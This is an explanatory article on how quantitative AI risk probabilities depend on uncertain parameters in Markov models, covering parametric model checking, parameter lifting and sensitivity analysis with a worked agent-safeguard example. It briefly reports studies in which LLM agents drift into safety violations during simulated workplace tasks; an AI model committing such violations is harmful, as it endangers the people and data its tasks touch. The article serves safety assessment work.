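# How Quantitative AI Risk Claims Depend on Uncertain Environment Parameters

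## What a safety probability is computed from

Quantitative risk assessment estimates how likely an AI system is to cause a particular kind of harm in a particular use. A typical result is "the chance of serious harm in this deployment is 0.1%". Analysts usually compute such a figure from an environment model rather than by counting harms, since the harms that matter most are rare or have not happened yet. An environment model is a mathematical description of the situations an AI system can meet and how likely each is to follow from the last. Its environment parameters are the numbers in it whose true values are uncertain, such as how often a hazard arises. Errors in these parameters carry over into the computed probability.

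Some researchers try to verify AI agents by computing the probability that an agent breaks a safety rule. These agents carry out tasks in many steps, usually chosen by a large language model (LLM). Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would require the same calculation using a model of the wider world. The field is young. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

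Misuse risk models estimate the damage that people could do with an AI system's help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) multiplies how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the sequence runs to its end and by the size of the harm. The product supports claims about, for example, the chance that annual cyber damages exceed some dollar amount.

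Developers also put risk figures into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry introduced the practice in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The standard definition, which the paper quotes, limits the claim to safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". So a safety case that includes a probability needs some model of that environment, even if no one has written it down.

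### States, transitions and policies

The simplest environment model is a Markov chain. It consists of states, which are the situations the system can be in, and transitions, which are moves from one state to the next. Each transition has a fixed probability, and the probabilities of the transitions out of a state add up to one. The next state depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there.

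States are needed because an agent's chance of success depends on what has already happened in the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeed 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. A cruder calculation ignores this and treats every step as an independent trial. In the paper's familiar example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error. A Markov chain can represent the effect of a failed edit by making "just after a failed edit" a state with its own transition probabilities. The paper does something similar with a three-state chain, in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Long-run survival in that chain depends mainly on how often the agent recovers from a contaminated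 state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state, an agent chooses an action, which affects which state comes next. For example, an MDP for an office assistant might have a state "draft ready" with two actions, sending the email and asking the user to check it. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Each transition probability in that chain is an average over the available actions, weighted by how often the policy picks them.

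A chain fitted to an agent's logs therefore describes the agent and its surroundings together. If the developer retrains the agent or the tasks change, the old transition probabilities may no longer hold.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) show in *SafetyDrift* how much the tasks can matter. They ran an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model through 40 simulated workplace tasks, sorted every step into one of five risk levels from "safe" to "violated", and counted the moves between levels. In research and communication tasks, an agent that reached even the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance stayed below 5% from every level. Pooling all the tasks gave 46% from the mild level, which matches none of the task types. The 85% may well be too high, because the labelling was based on which tool the agent used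 and did not account for whether, for example, the agent had removed the confidential parts of an email before sending it. But the labelling would have to be very inaccurate to explain the whole gap between task types.

### A small example

An AI agent with a fixed policy can be modeled as a Markov chain. In this example, the chain has four states: Working, Hazard, Harm and Safe end. The agent starts in Working. At each step there, a hazard arises with probability *p*, the deployment ends safely with probability *d*, and otherwise work continues. When a hazard arises, the safeguard meant to catch it fails with probability *q*, and harm follows. If the safeguard works, the agent returns to Working. The system never leaves Harm or Safe end.

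The values are invented, but the evidence behind them is of the kind a developer might really have.

| Parameter | Meaning | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | chance that a hazard arises at a step | 10 hazards in 10,000 observed steps | 0.001 |
| *q* | chance that the safeguard fails in a hazard | 1 miss in 100 staged hazards | 0.01 |
| *d* | chance that the deployment ends safely at a step | deployments average about 100 steps | 0.01 |

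The quantity of interest is a reachability probability, the probability that the system ever enters a given state, in this case Harm. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, give the standard method, which is to write one equation per state. The chance of reaching Harm from a state equals the average of the chances from each possible next state, weighted by the transition probabilities. From Harm itself the chance is 1, and from Safe end it is 0. Write *w* for the chance starting from Working and *h* for the chance starting from Hazard. Then:

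$$h = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times w$$

$$w = 0.001 \times h + 0.01 \times 0 + 0.989 \times w$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 0.01001 × *w* = 0.00001, so *w* is 0.000999, or about 0.1%. As a rough check, a 100-step deployment meets 0.1 hazards on average and the safeguard misses 1 hazard in 100, so there is about one harm per thousand deployments.

Without the Safe end state, the agent would keep meeting hazards forever, and the probability of eventual harm would be 1 for any safeguard that could fail, however good. Because "violated" is the only state the agent cannot leave in Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain, they find that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. Of their 157 actual runs on system administration and debugging tasks, 6 ended in a violation. They are aware of this issue and therefore report probabilities within a fixed number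 of steps. A probability of harm always needs a stated period, which in the example is one deployment.

### Where the numbers come from

The usual way to estimate a transition probability is to count how often the transition occurs in recorded data. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2025), which presents software that monitors agents and intervenes when a violation looks likely, gives the example of a household robot. Of 184 recorded moves from the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen", 31 led to the state in which the stove was on, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or 16.85%.

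Counting works well for common events. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a procedure that turns records of LLM agents' runs into a chain ending in success or failure, puts an uncertainty interval around each transition probability, and checks the chain against runs not used to fit it. On seven simulated agent frameworks, the fitted and observed success curves never differed by more than 0.053. That is a good fit for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, but if a harm's probability is supposed to be 0.001, an error of that size would be about 50 times the probability itself.

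In the running example, the developer has probably never seen the harm. The 10,000 observed steps amount to roughly 100 deployments and contain 10 hazards, so at a miss rate of 1% the expected number of harms is 0.1. The developer therefore gets the 0.1% by multiplying the frequency of hazards by the safeguard's failure rate, rather than by counting harms. This method is attractive because it can estimate the probability of events too rare to count, but the estimate depends on the intermediate calculations being right.

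One easily missed step is that the developer measured *q* on staged hazards and then used it for real ones. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study a similar step in tests of dangerous capabilities, where evaluators start an agent from prepared states at successive milestones of a harmful task. To draw conclusions about deployment from these tests, they must assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches in deployment than from the prepared ones, whatever happened earlier. They call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests do not check it. In the running example, the corresponding assumption is that the safeguard does no worse on real hazards than on staged ones. Testing a hundred more staged hazards would make the estimate of *q* more precise but would not show whether this assumption holds.

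### Chance in the model and confidence in the model

Even if all three values were exactly right, we could say only that about one deployment in a thousand ends in harm, not whether the next one will. This uncertainty is aleatory, which means it comes from chance within a known model. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about which model or value is right. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a car in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. If engineers repeatedly apply the same force to the car, its speed will vary for reasons too complicated to track, and that variation is aleatory. If they know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, and they can reduce it by weighing the car.

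The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. In the running example, *p* describes a chance event, and the developer is also unsure of *p*. Badings and colleagues treat such cases as epistemic uncertainty about aleatory uncertainty. Watching the agent for longer would reduce the developer's uncertainty about *p* but would not make hazards rarer.

Nuclear regulators have long used this distinction. In its guide NUREG-1855 (2017), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers the aleatory part already represented in a probabilistic model of a reactor, so it focuses on the epistemic part. It divides that into doubt about parameter values, about how to model something, and about what the model leaves out. It also warns that most events in such a model are relatively rare, so data are scarce and the uncertainties can be significant.

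The calculation above shows none of this. A standard MDP or Markov chain treats its transition probabilities as precisely known, which Suilen and colleagues call a restrictive assumption. One miss in 100 staged hazards gives *q* = 0.01, and so do 100 misses in 10,000. The answer is 0.1% in both cases, although the developer who staged 10,000 hazards knows much more about *q*.

Readers easily confuse two kinds of probability, partly because they share a name. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed using "frequency" for how often something would happen over many repeated trials, even imaginary ones, and "probability" for a person's degree of belief. They had noticed that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, somebody asks "How confident are you in the curve?", and they thought this good question needed a framework for answering it. Their framework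 puts a probability on the frequency, so an analyst can be 90% confident that damage of a given size happens no more often than a stated rate. In those terms, the 0.1% is an estimated frequency with no statement of confidence attached.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, make the same point with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose past forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% measures how good the forecasting is, and it is separate from the forecast, which may itself be a probability. They add that a developer can make a weaker claim about safety and hold it with more confidence.

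Some published results state both numbers. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four milestones and an agent that has failed all ten tests at each. They show that this record supports, at 97.5% confidence, the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in a campaign of up to 169 attempts. The 1% is a probability within their model. The 97.5% describes the testing procedure, which would at most 2.5% of the time approve an agent that exceeds the limit. But the 169 attempts assume that every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts. The confidence level accounts for chance in the test results, but not for a wrong assumption about whether the agent keeps its progress.

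If the chain describes the deployment and the three values are right, the 0.1% means that about one deployment in a thousand ends in harm. The calculation does not establish 0.1% as an upper limit. If the safeguard really misses 3% of hazards, a batch of 100 staged hazards would still show at most one miss about one time in five. The developer would then report a probability of harm of 0.1% or less, when the true figure is 0.3%.

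## Writing the probability as a formula in the unknown parameters

The 0.1% in the running example depends on estimates of *p*, *q* and *d*, and a developer who revises one of them has to solve the equations again. If the developer instead solves the equations once with *p*, *q* and *d* left as letters, they get a formula for the probability of harm that works for any values of the three.

In a parametric Markov model, the transition probabilities are formulas, usually polynomials, in named unknowns called parameters. The transitions out of Working have probabilities *p*, *d* and 1 − *p* − *d*, and those out of Hazard have probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*. Choosing a value for each parameter turns a parametric Markov chain into an ordinary one, as long as the results are still probabilities (for example, *p* + *d* cannot exceed 1). One parametric chain therefore represents infinitely many ordinary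 chains. A parametric MDP is a parametric chain with actions added.

The same letter can appear in several places. If an agent meets hazards both when it reads email and when it opens files, and one safeguard covers both, using *q* for the safeguard's miss rate in both places records that the rate is unknown but the same. Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, explain the benefit with a coin of unknown bias. The bias could be anything, but it should not change with what an agent remembers when it flips the coin. Models that give each transition its own independent interval allow the bias to change in this way, and their results are often too pessimistic.

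### Eliminating states

The usual way to get the formula is state elimination, which removes the intermediate states one at a time without changing the probability of reaching the target. Jansen and colleagues describe two operations. The first bypasses a state by adding direct transitions from the states before it to the states after it, multiplying the probabilities along each route. The second removes a self-loop, a transition from a state back to itself, by dividing the state's other transition probabilities by one minus the loop's probability. This works because the system will eventually leave any state that it has some chance of leaving, so only the relative probabilities of the exits matter.

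In the running example, Hazard is the only state to bypass. The route from Working through Hazard to Harm has probability *pq*, so Working gets a direct transition to Harm with that probability. The route from Working through Hazard and back has probability *p*(1 − *q*). Adding this to the existing self-loop of 1 − *p* − *d* gives a loop of 1 − *d* − *pq*. Working now has a transition to Harm (*pq*), a transition to Safe end (*d*) and the loop. One minus the loop's probability is *d* + *pq*, and dividing by it gives the chance *w* of reaching Harm from Working:

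$$w = \frac{pq}{d + pq}$$

The equations from the numerical calculation lead to the same place. With letters instead of numbers, they combine into

$$w = p\,(q + (1-q)\,w) + (1-p-d)\,w$$

and collecting the terms in *w* gives (*d* + *pq*) × *w* = *pq*. At the developer's estimates this is 0.00001/0.01001, or 0.000999, as before.

Unlike the single figure, the formula shows that the probability of harm depends on *p* and *q* only through their product, which is the chance per step that a hazard arises and gets past the safeguard. Halving the rate of hazards therefore reduces the probability exactly as much as halving the safeguard's miss rate. The probability of harm is at most 0.1% only if *pq* is at most *d*/999, which is 0.00001001 when *d* is 0.01. The estimated value of *pq* is 0.00001, so the developer would exceed this limit if either *p* or *q* were just over a tenth of one percent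 higher than estimated.

Elimination uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so for a finite chain whose transition probabilities are polynomials, the result is a rational function, meaning one polynomial divided by another. If the chain has no cycles, elimination creates no self-loops and the result is a polynomial.

The formula may be very long, though. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a process with *n* successive steps, where step *i* has its own failure probability *x*ᵢ. The chance of getting through every step is (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*ₙ), which has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. In general, the formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, but for a fixed number of parameters it grows only polynomially with the number of states.

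### When a parameter can be zero

The formula applies only when *d* + *pq* is not zero. If *d* is 0 and *pq* is positive, it gives 1, which is correct because the deployment has no safe end. If *d* and *pq* are both 0, it gives 0/0, but the true probability of harm is 0 because no route leads to Harm. So when *d* is 0, raising *pq* from zero to one in a billion raises the probability of harm from 0 to 1.

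Parameter values are graph-preserving if they keep the probability of every possible transition in the chain above zero. The rational function is guaranteed to give the correct reachability probability only for these values. Winkler and colleagues state that the reachability probability varies continuously over graph-preserving values. At other values it can drop abruptly, but it is never higher than the limit approached from nearby values.

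For a probability of harm, this means that an upper limit that holds for all small positive values of a parameter also holds at zero, but a limit that holds at zero may not hold for small positive values. A developer who has never seen the safeguard fail might set *q* to 0 and compute a probability of harm of 0. If the deployment is open-ended, that result puts no upper limit on the probability of harm with a safeguard that fails once in a million hazards.

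Real deployments do end, so *d* is not zero, but the probability of harm changes sharply when *d* is close to zero. With *pq* at 0.00001, the probability is 0.1% when *d* is 0.01, about 1% when *d* is 0.001, 9% when *d* is 0.0001 and 50% when *d* is 0.00001. If a developer gives the range of *d* as 0 to 0.01, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) handles transition probabilities that can be zero by splitting the parameter range into pieces. If two parameters each run from 0 to 1, the pieces are the inside of the square, its four edges and its four corners. On each edge and corner, the analyst deletes the transitions whose probability is zero and analyses the smaller chain. With *n* parameters there can be 3ⁿ pieces, so using ranges that exclude zero takes less computation. Excluding zero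 from the range for *d* requires evidence that deployments end.

### When the agent can choose

In a parametric MDP, each policy produces its own parametric chain and so its own formula. Suppose that when a hazard arises, the agent in the running example can rely on the safeguard or stop and ask a human reviewer, who misses 2% of hazards. The probability of harm is *pq*/(*d* + *pq*) if the agent always relies on the safeguard, and 0.02*p*/(*d* + 0.02*p*) if it always asks the reviewer.

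The safeguard is the better choice when *q* is below 0.02, and the reviewer is better above that. The lowest achievable probability of harm therefore follows the first formula up to *q* = 0.02 and is constant from there on. No single rational function has that shape, so the lowest probability is piecewise rational, with a new piece wherever the best policy changes.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of states. Winkler and colleagues construct parametric MDPs with only *n* + 2 states in which any set of policies that includes a best one for every parameter value must contain at least 2ⁿ policies. Junges and colleagues remark that computing a formula for every policy has little practical relevance.

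The analyst also has to decide which policy the claim is about. If nobody knows how the agent will behave, the relevant figure is the highest probability of harm under any policy. If the developer controls the policy, the relevant figure may be the lowest probability, but the piecewise curve assumes the developer knows *q* before choosing. A developer who knows only that *q* is between 0.01 and 0.03 must choose one policy for the whole range. With *p* and *d* at their estimates, asking the reviewer gives a 0.2% probability of harm whatever *q* is, and relying on the safeguard gives between 0.1% and 0.3%. Finding one policy for a whole range is a separate, harder problem, and Jansen and colleagues note that the best such policy may need to use information from earlier steps.

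### Checking a limit over a range of values

Parameter synthesis is the use of these models to find acceptable parameter values. A set of parameter values is called a region, and the simplest region is a rectangle with one range per parameter. Suppose the developer believes that *p* is between 0.0005 and 0.0015 and *q* is between 0.01 and 0.03, assumes that *d* is 0.01, and wants the probability of harm to be at most 0.25%.

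Some values in the region meet the limit, since the original estimates give 0.1%. This is weak evidence of safety, because the developer does not choose the true values. Checking whether any values meet the limit is more useful in design, where an engineer may want to know what miss rate would be good enough. Searching for values that break the limit is also useful, because a single plausible set refutes the claim that the whole region is safe.

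A safety claim usually needs every value in the region to meet the limit. This region doesn't satisfy that, because the highest *p* and *q* together give 0.45%. The developer can then divide the region into safe parts, where every value meets the limit, and unsafe parts, where none does. The limit allows *pq* up to about 0.0000251. Cutting both ranges in half makes four rectangles. In the one with low *p* and low *q*, *pq* is at most 0.00002, so the whole rectangle is safe. The other three each contain both safe and unsafe values. Cutting each of those into four gives six more safe rectangles, one unsafe rectangle and five undecided ones. By area, 10/16 of the region is safe, 1/16 is unsafe and 5/16 is undecided.

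The undecided rectangles lie along the curve where *pq* equals 0.0000251. More cutting makes them smaller but never gets rid of them, because rectangles cannot fit a curve exactly. Software therefore stops when it has decided a set share of the region, such as 95%. These shares measure area, so the developer could say that the deployment has a 10/16 chance of being safe only by assuming that all values in the region are equally likely.

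### Parameter lifting

Checking a rectangle is easy in the running example because *w* always rises with *p* and *q*, so we know which corner is worst. In a larger model, raising a parameter may make the target more likely from one state and less likely from another, and the worst value can then be anywhere in the range. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever*, introduced parameter lifting to handle such models. It finds a bound on the probability that holds for the whole rectangle, without computing the formula.

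Jansen and colleagues work through a small example. A process moves first to state A with probability *r* and otherwise to state B. From A, it moves to B with probability *s* and otherwise reaches the target. From B, it moves to A with probability *s* and otherwise reaches a dead end. The value of *r* can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and *s* from 0.4 to 0.7. The claim to check is that the process reaches the target with probability at most 0.8. Raising *s* makes the target less likely from A but more likely from B.

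1. Give each state its own copy of the parameter, so that *s* at A and *s* at B can differ. This keeps all the original cases, in which the copies are equal, and adds some impossible ones.
2. Replace each copy by a choice between the two ends of its range. The ends are enough because, once a parameter affects only one state, the probability of reaching the target either never falls or never rises as the parameter increases. The result is an ordinary MDP in which the actions are "low" and "high".
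3. Compute the highest probability of reaching the target under any policy, using standard software for MDPs. Here the best choices are *r* = 0.8, *s* = 0.4 at A and *s* = 0.7 at B, which give 47/60, or about 0.78.

Since 0.78 is below 0.8, the claim holds for every *r* and *s* in the rectangle. The bound is loose, however, because *s* cannot be 0.4 and 0.7 at once. State elimination gives the exact formula, (*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*)/(1 + *s*), and its highest value in the rectangle is about 0.63. If the limit had been 0.7, the claim would still be true, but lifting would not have proved it.

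Cutting the rectangle and repeating the procedure on each piece can tighten the bound, because the two copies of *s* can differ less over a narrower range. One cut is enough here, giving a bound of 0.70 for *s* between 0.4 and 0.55 and 0.69 for *s* between 0.55 and 0.7. Lifting never classifies an unsafe region as safe, although it can fail to show that a safe region is safe.

The method needs a graph-preserving rectangle that includes its end points, and transition formulas simple enough that their extremes lie at its corners. Jansen and colleagues say almost all examples in the literature meet these conditions. In the running example, each parameter appears at only one state, so giving each state its own copy of the parameters changes nothing, and lifting gives the exact range, 0.05% to 0.45%.

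Lifting an MDP produces a game with two players, one choosing the agent's actions and the other choosing between the ends of the parameter ranges. If the analyst wants the highest probability of harm under any policy, the players have the same aim and the game reduces to an MDP. If the analyst wants the lowest probability the agent can achieve, the players are opponents. The bound then has a second source of looseness, because solving the game means finding one policy that works for all the parameter values.

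Researchers are still extending the method. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) develops finer approximations for chains. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) takes models in which events happen in continuous time, converts time into discrete steps, and then applies lifting.

### What the tools can handle

PARAM, an early tool for parametric models, computes formulas by state elimination. Storm, a general program for checking probabilistic models, does the same and also performs parameter lifting. The PROPhESY toolbox is built around Storm and divides regions into safe, unsafe and undecided parts. It can also use solvers, programs that decide exactly whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution.

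Junges and colleagues tested PROPhESY on standard problems with a time limit of one hour. The table shows four of these problems. The formula times are for the fastest of the 18 configurations they tried.

| Model | Parameters | States | Time to compute the formula | Share of region decided by lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with unreliable gates | 2 | 384,772 | 88 seconds | 98% in 5 minutes |
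| Larger version of the circuit | 2 | 1,697,732 | 51 minutes | 98% in 31 minutes |
| Protocol for five computers in a ring | 1 | 33 | under 0.1 seconds | 66% in an hour |
| Network scheduler | 8 | 52 | under 0.1 seconds | 12% in an hour |

The number of parameters limits lifting more than the number of states does. Lifting decided nearly all of the region for a circuit with 1.7 million states, but only an eighth of the region for a scheduler with 52 states. The scheduler has eight parameters, so cutting each parameter's range in half divides the region into 256 pieces. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit for lifting at about 15 parameters, unless the links between states matter little.

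In the ring protocol, one parameter governs every computer, so lifting discards a lot of information when it gives each state its own copy. Lifting decided 64% of the region within milliseconds but only 2% more in the rest of the hour. The exact solvers decided 99% within 15 seconds, although they did much worse than lifting on the circuits.

The time needed to compute the formula can also vary widely between configurations. For a ring of seven computers, which has 129 states, 11 of the 18 configurations succeeded, most within about a second. The other seven were still running after an hour. Much of this difference comes from the order in which the software eliminates the states.

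Searching for one set of values that meets a limit is feasible for much larger problems. Jansen and colleagues report finding such values for chains with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters. The method starts from a guess, replaces the equations near it with simpler linear ones, solves those for a better guess, and checks each result on the real model. In one case, the parameters described how a satellite should switch between orbits, and the search took about five minutes to find a rule that avoided collisions with probability 0.995. An analyst could use the same kind of search to look for parameter values that break a safety limit, though failing to find any would not prove that none exist.

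Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, study chains whose transition probabilities are outputs of machine-learning models. For example, a model might use a patient's age and test results to predict the chance of moving from one condition to another. The unknowns are then the patient's features, and the analyst looks for the highest probability of a bad outcome among, say, all patients over 65. Maaz and Chan turn this into an optimisation problem and solve it up to 100 times faster than existing solvers, with a guarantee that the answer is the true optimum. That optimum is calculated from the learned model's predictions, which may be wrong.

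Complexity theory explains why the number of parameters matters so much. Winkler and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether some parameter values meet a limit. If the number of parameters is fixed, an algorithm can solve this problem for chains in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. For MDPs, also with a fixed number of parameters, the problem is in NP, so a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but may not be able to find one quickly.

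If the number of parameters can grow, the problem is complete for the complexity class ETR, at least when the limit is non-strict (≤ or ≥). It is then as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root, and every known algorithm takes at least exponential time in the worst case. The result holds even for acyclic chains in which every unknown probability is *x* or 1 − *x*, because such chains can encode any polynomial inequality. Proving that a whole region is safe is no easier, since it means showing that no values in the region break the limit.

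An analyst therefore has a practical reason to use few parameters. Assuming one hazard rate for every kind of task, for example, would make the model easier to analyse, but it would leave out differences between kinds of task as large as those in Dhodapkar and Pishori's simulations.

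## Finding the parameters that matter most

A developer who can run only one more round of testing has to decide which parameter to study. Sensitivity analysis ranks a model's inputs by how much they affect its output, but reasonable methods can give different rankings. In the running example, the hazard rate *p* ranks first under one common method, *p* ties with the safeguard's miss rate *q* under another, and *q* ranks first under a third.

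### Differentiating the equations

The partial derivative of the probability of harm with respect to a parameter measures how fast the probability changes as that parameter changes and the others stay fixed. This measure is local, so it describes the model only near one set of parameter values. An analyst who has a formula for the probability can differentiate it directly. If the formula is too long to compute, the analyst can differentiate the linear equations from which it is derived.

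Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, write these equations as *x* = *Ax* + *b*. For a probability of harm, *x* lists the chance of harm from each state, *A* holds the probabilities of moving between states that the system can leave, and *b* holds the probabilities of moving straight to Harm. With ∂ for the derivative with respect to one parameter, the product rule gives

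$$\partial x = (\partial A)\,x + A\,\partial x + \partial b$$

and collecting the terms in ∂*x* gives

$$(I - A)\,\partial x = (\partial A)\,x + \partial b$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The original equations rearrange to (*I* − *A*)*x* = *b*, which has the same matrix on the left. Computing one derivative therefore takes about as long as computing the probability itself.

In the running example, the equations are *h* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*w* and *w* = *ph* + (1 − *p* − *d*)*w*. Differentiating them with respect to *p* gives

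$$\partial h = (1-q)\,\partial w$$

$$\partial w = (h - w) + p\,\partial h + (1-p-d)\,\partial w$$

and eliminating ∂*h* leaves (*d* + *pq*) × ∂*w* = *h* − *w*. At the developer's estimates this is 0.01001 × ∂*w* = 0.00999, so the derivative is 0.998, or about 1.0.

The derivative is the number of times the agent is in Working per deployment, about 1/0.01001 or 99.9, multiplied by 0.00999, the amount that being in Hazard instead of Working adds to its chance of harm. The derivative for *q* works the same way. The agent meets about 0.1 hazards per deployment, and a miss raises the chance of harm from almost 0 to 1, so the derivative is about 0.1. For *d* it is about −0.1, because each of the 99.9 visits to Working is a chance to end the deployment and remove the remaining 0.1% risk.

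Reliability engineers have long used a similar quantity, Birnbaum's measure of component importance, to find the weak points of a system.

### Three rankings of the same parameters

The probability of harm has a much larger derivative with respect to *p* than to *q*. Adding 0.001 to *p* raises the probability by about 0.1 percentage points, while adding 0.001 to *q* raises it by only 0.01 percentage points. But these changes are not comparable, because adding 0.001 doubles *p* and increases *q* by only a tenth.

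Elasticity removes this problem by using percentages. It is the percentage change in the result for each one percent change in the input, or the derivative multiplied by the input and divided by the result:

$$\text{elasticity of } w \text{ with respect to } p = \frac{p}{w} \times \frac{\partial w}{\partial p}$$

The elasticity is the same for *p* and *q*, at 1 − *w*, or 0.999, because the probability of harm depends only on their product. Elasticity is more useful to a developer choosing between a project that would halve the hazards and one that would halve the misses.

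Neither ranking accounts for how well the developer knows each number. An estimate's standard error is the typical size of its error due to chance in the data. For a rate estimated by counting rare events, it is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the count. The developer saw 10 hazards, 1 miss and about 100 safe endings, so the standard errors are about 32% of *p*, 100% of *q* and 10% of *d*. Multiplying each standard error by the corresponding derivative shows how far error in that parameter could plausibly move the result.

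| Parameter | Derivative | Elasticity | Standard error | Effect of one standard error on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0003 | 0.03 percentage points |
| *q* | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 percentage points |
| *d* | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.01 percentage points |

*q* comes first in this ranking. Its standard error alone could double the reported 0.1% and accounts for about 90% of the variance (the average squared error) in the result. The square-root rule is crude for a single miss, but *q* is so far ahead that a better rule is unlikely to change the order.

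This is the ranking to use when deciding what to test. If the observed rates stayed the same, staging another 100 hazards would reduce the standard error of the probability of harm from 105% of the estimate to 78%. Watching another 10,000 steps would reduce it only to 102%.

### Where one more sample helps most

*Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) studies the same choice with a simulated vehicle that collects a package and takes it to a warehouse. The vehicle crosses a grid with five types of terrain. On each type, it has some probability of slipping and staying in place for that step. The expected journey is 25.51 steps when these probabilities are estimated from a few samples of each terrain, but 21.62 steps with the true probabilities.

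| Terrain | Samples | Estimated chance of slipping | True chance | Derivative of journey length | Change in upper bound per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Terrain 4 has the largest derivative, but it also has the most samples, so one more would hardly change its estimate. Terrain 3 has a derivative of zero because the route never crosses it, so the large error in its estimate doesn't affect the result.

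Badings and colleagues account for sample size by giving each slipping probability an interval that narrows as samples accumulate, which makes the model a robust Markov chain. They use the worst values in these intervals to compute an upper bound on the journey length, then differentiate that bound with respect to the number of samples of each terrain. One more sample of terrain 1 lowers the bound by about 2.74 steps, roughly 40 times as much as one more sample of terrain 4.

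Given the true values, terrain 1 was the right choice. The published figures fit a route with four moves on terrain 1 and five on terrain 4. A vehicle that slips with probability *v* needs 1/(1 − *v*) attempts per move on average, so the error in *v* for terrain 1 adds 2.7 steps to the estimated journey, while the error for terrain 4 adds only 0.7. The designers would not know the true values, but they could compute the table's last column without them.

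### Models with many parameters

Computing every derivative this way requires solving one system of equations per parameter, which is slow if there are thousands. Badings and colleagues avoid this when the analyst needs only the *k* parameters with the highest derivatives. They give each parameter a switch that is either 0 or 1, require exactly *k* switches to be 1, and maximise the sum of the derivatives that are switched on. Problems with such switches can be very hard to solve, so the method lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. They prove that it always has a best solution in which every switch is exactly 0 or 1, so allowing values in between does not change the maximum. Because the program ranks derivatives by signed value, an analyst who wants the most influential parameters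 in either direction has to run it once for the highest and once for the lowest.

The largest grid world in the experiments had 1.28 million states and 1,000 terrain types. Computing the expected journey took 15 minutes, and finding the ten highest derivatives and their values took 27 minutes. Computing all 1,000 derivatives would have taken an estimated ten hours, assuming a separate system of equations for each parameter. But the expected number of visits to each state is the same for every parameter, so an analyst could compute the visits once and get each derivative by multiplication. The linear program's real advantage is therefore probably smaller than these times suggest.

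The million-state result also applies only to chains without intervals. With intervals, the software reached the one-hour time limit before it could compute the bound for a model of 80,000 states. For a model with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, computing the bound took almost six minutes, and finding the most useful parameter to sample took less than four seconds more. So an analyst who can compute the bound can get this ranking with little extra computing time.

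Badings and colleagues then used the derivatives to choose samples one batch at a time, in a grid world with 100 terrain types and in a drone model with 1,053 parameters. The upper bound approached the true value faster than when they sampled evenly, chose the widest interval, or weighted each interval's width by the expected number of visits.

*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) also accounts for the cost of tests. Its software divides a testing budget between a system's components in proportion to the derivatives, then runs as many tests of each component as its share allows. It gives more weight to requirements that are still far from settled. In a simulated check of a system that monitors patients at home, it settled three reliability requirements at a testing cost of 55,000 units, compared with 125,000 when every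 component got an equal share.

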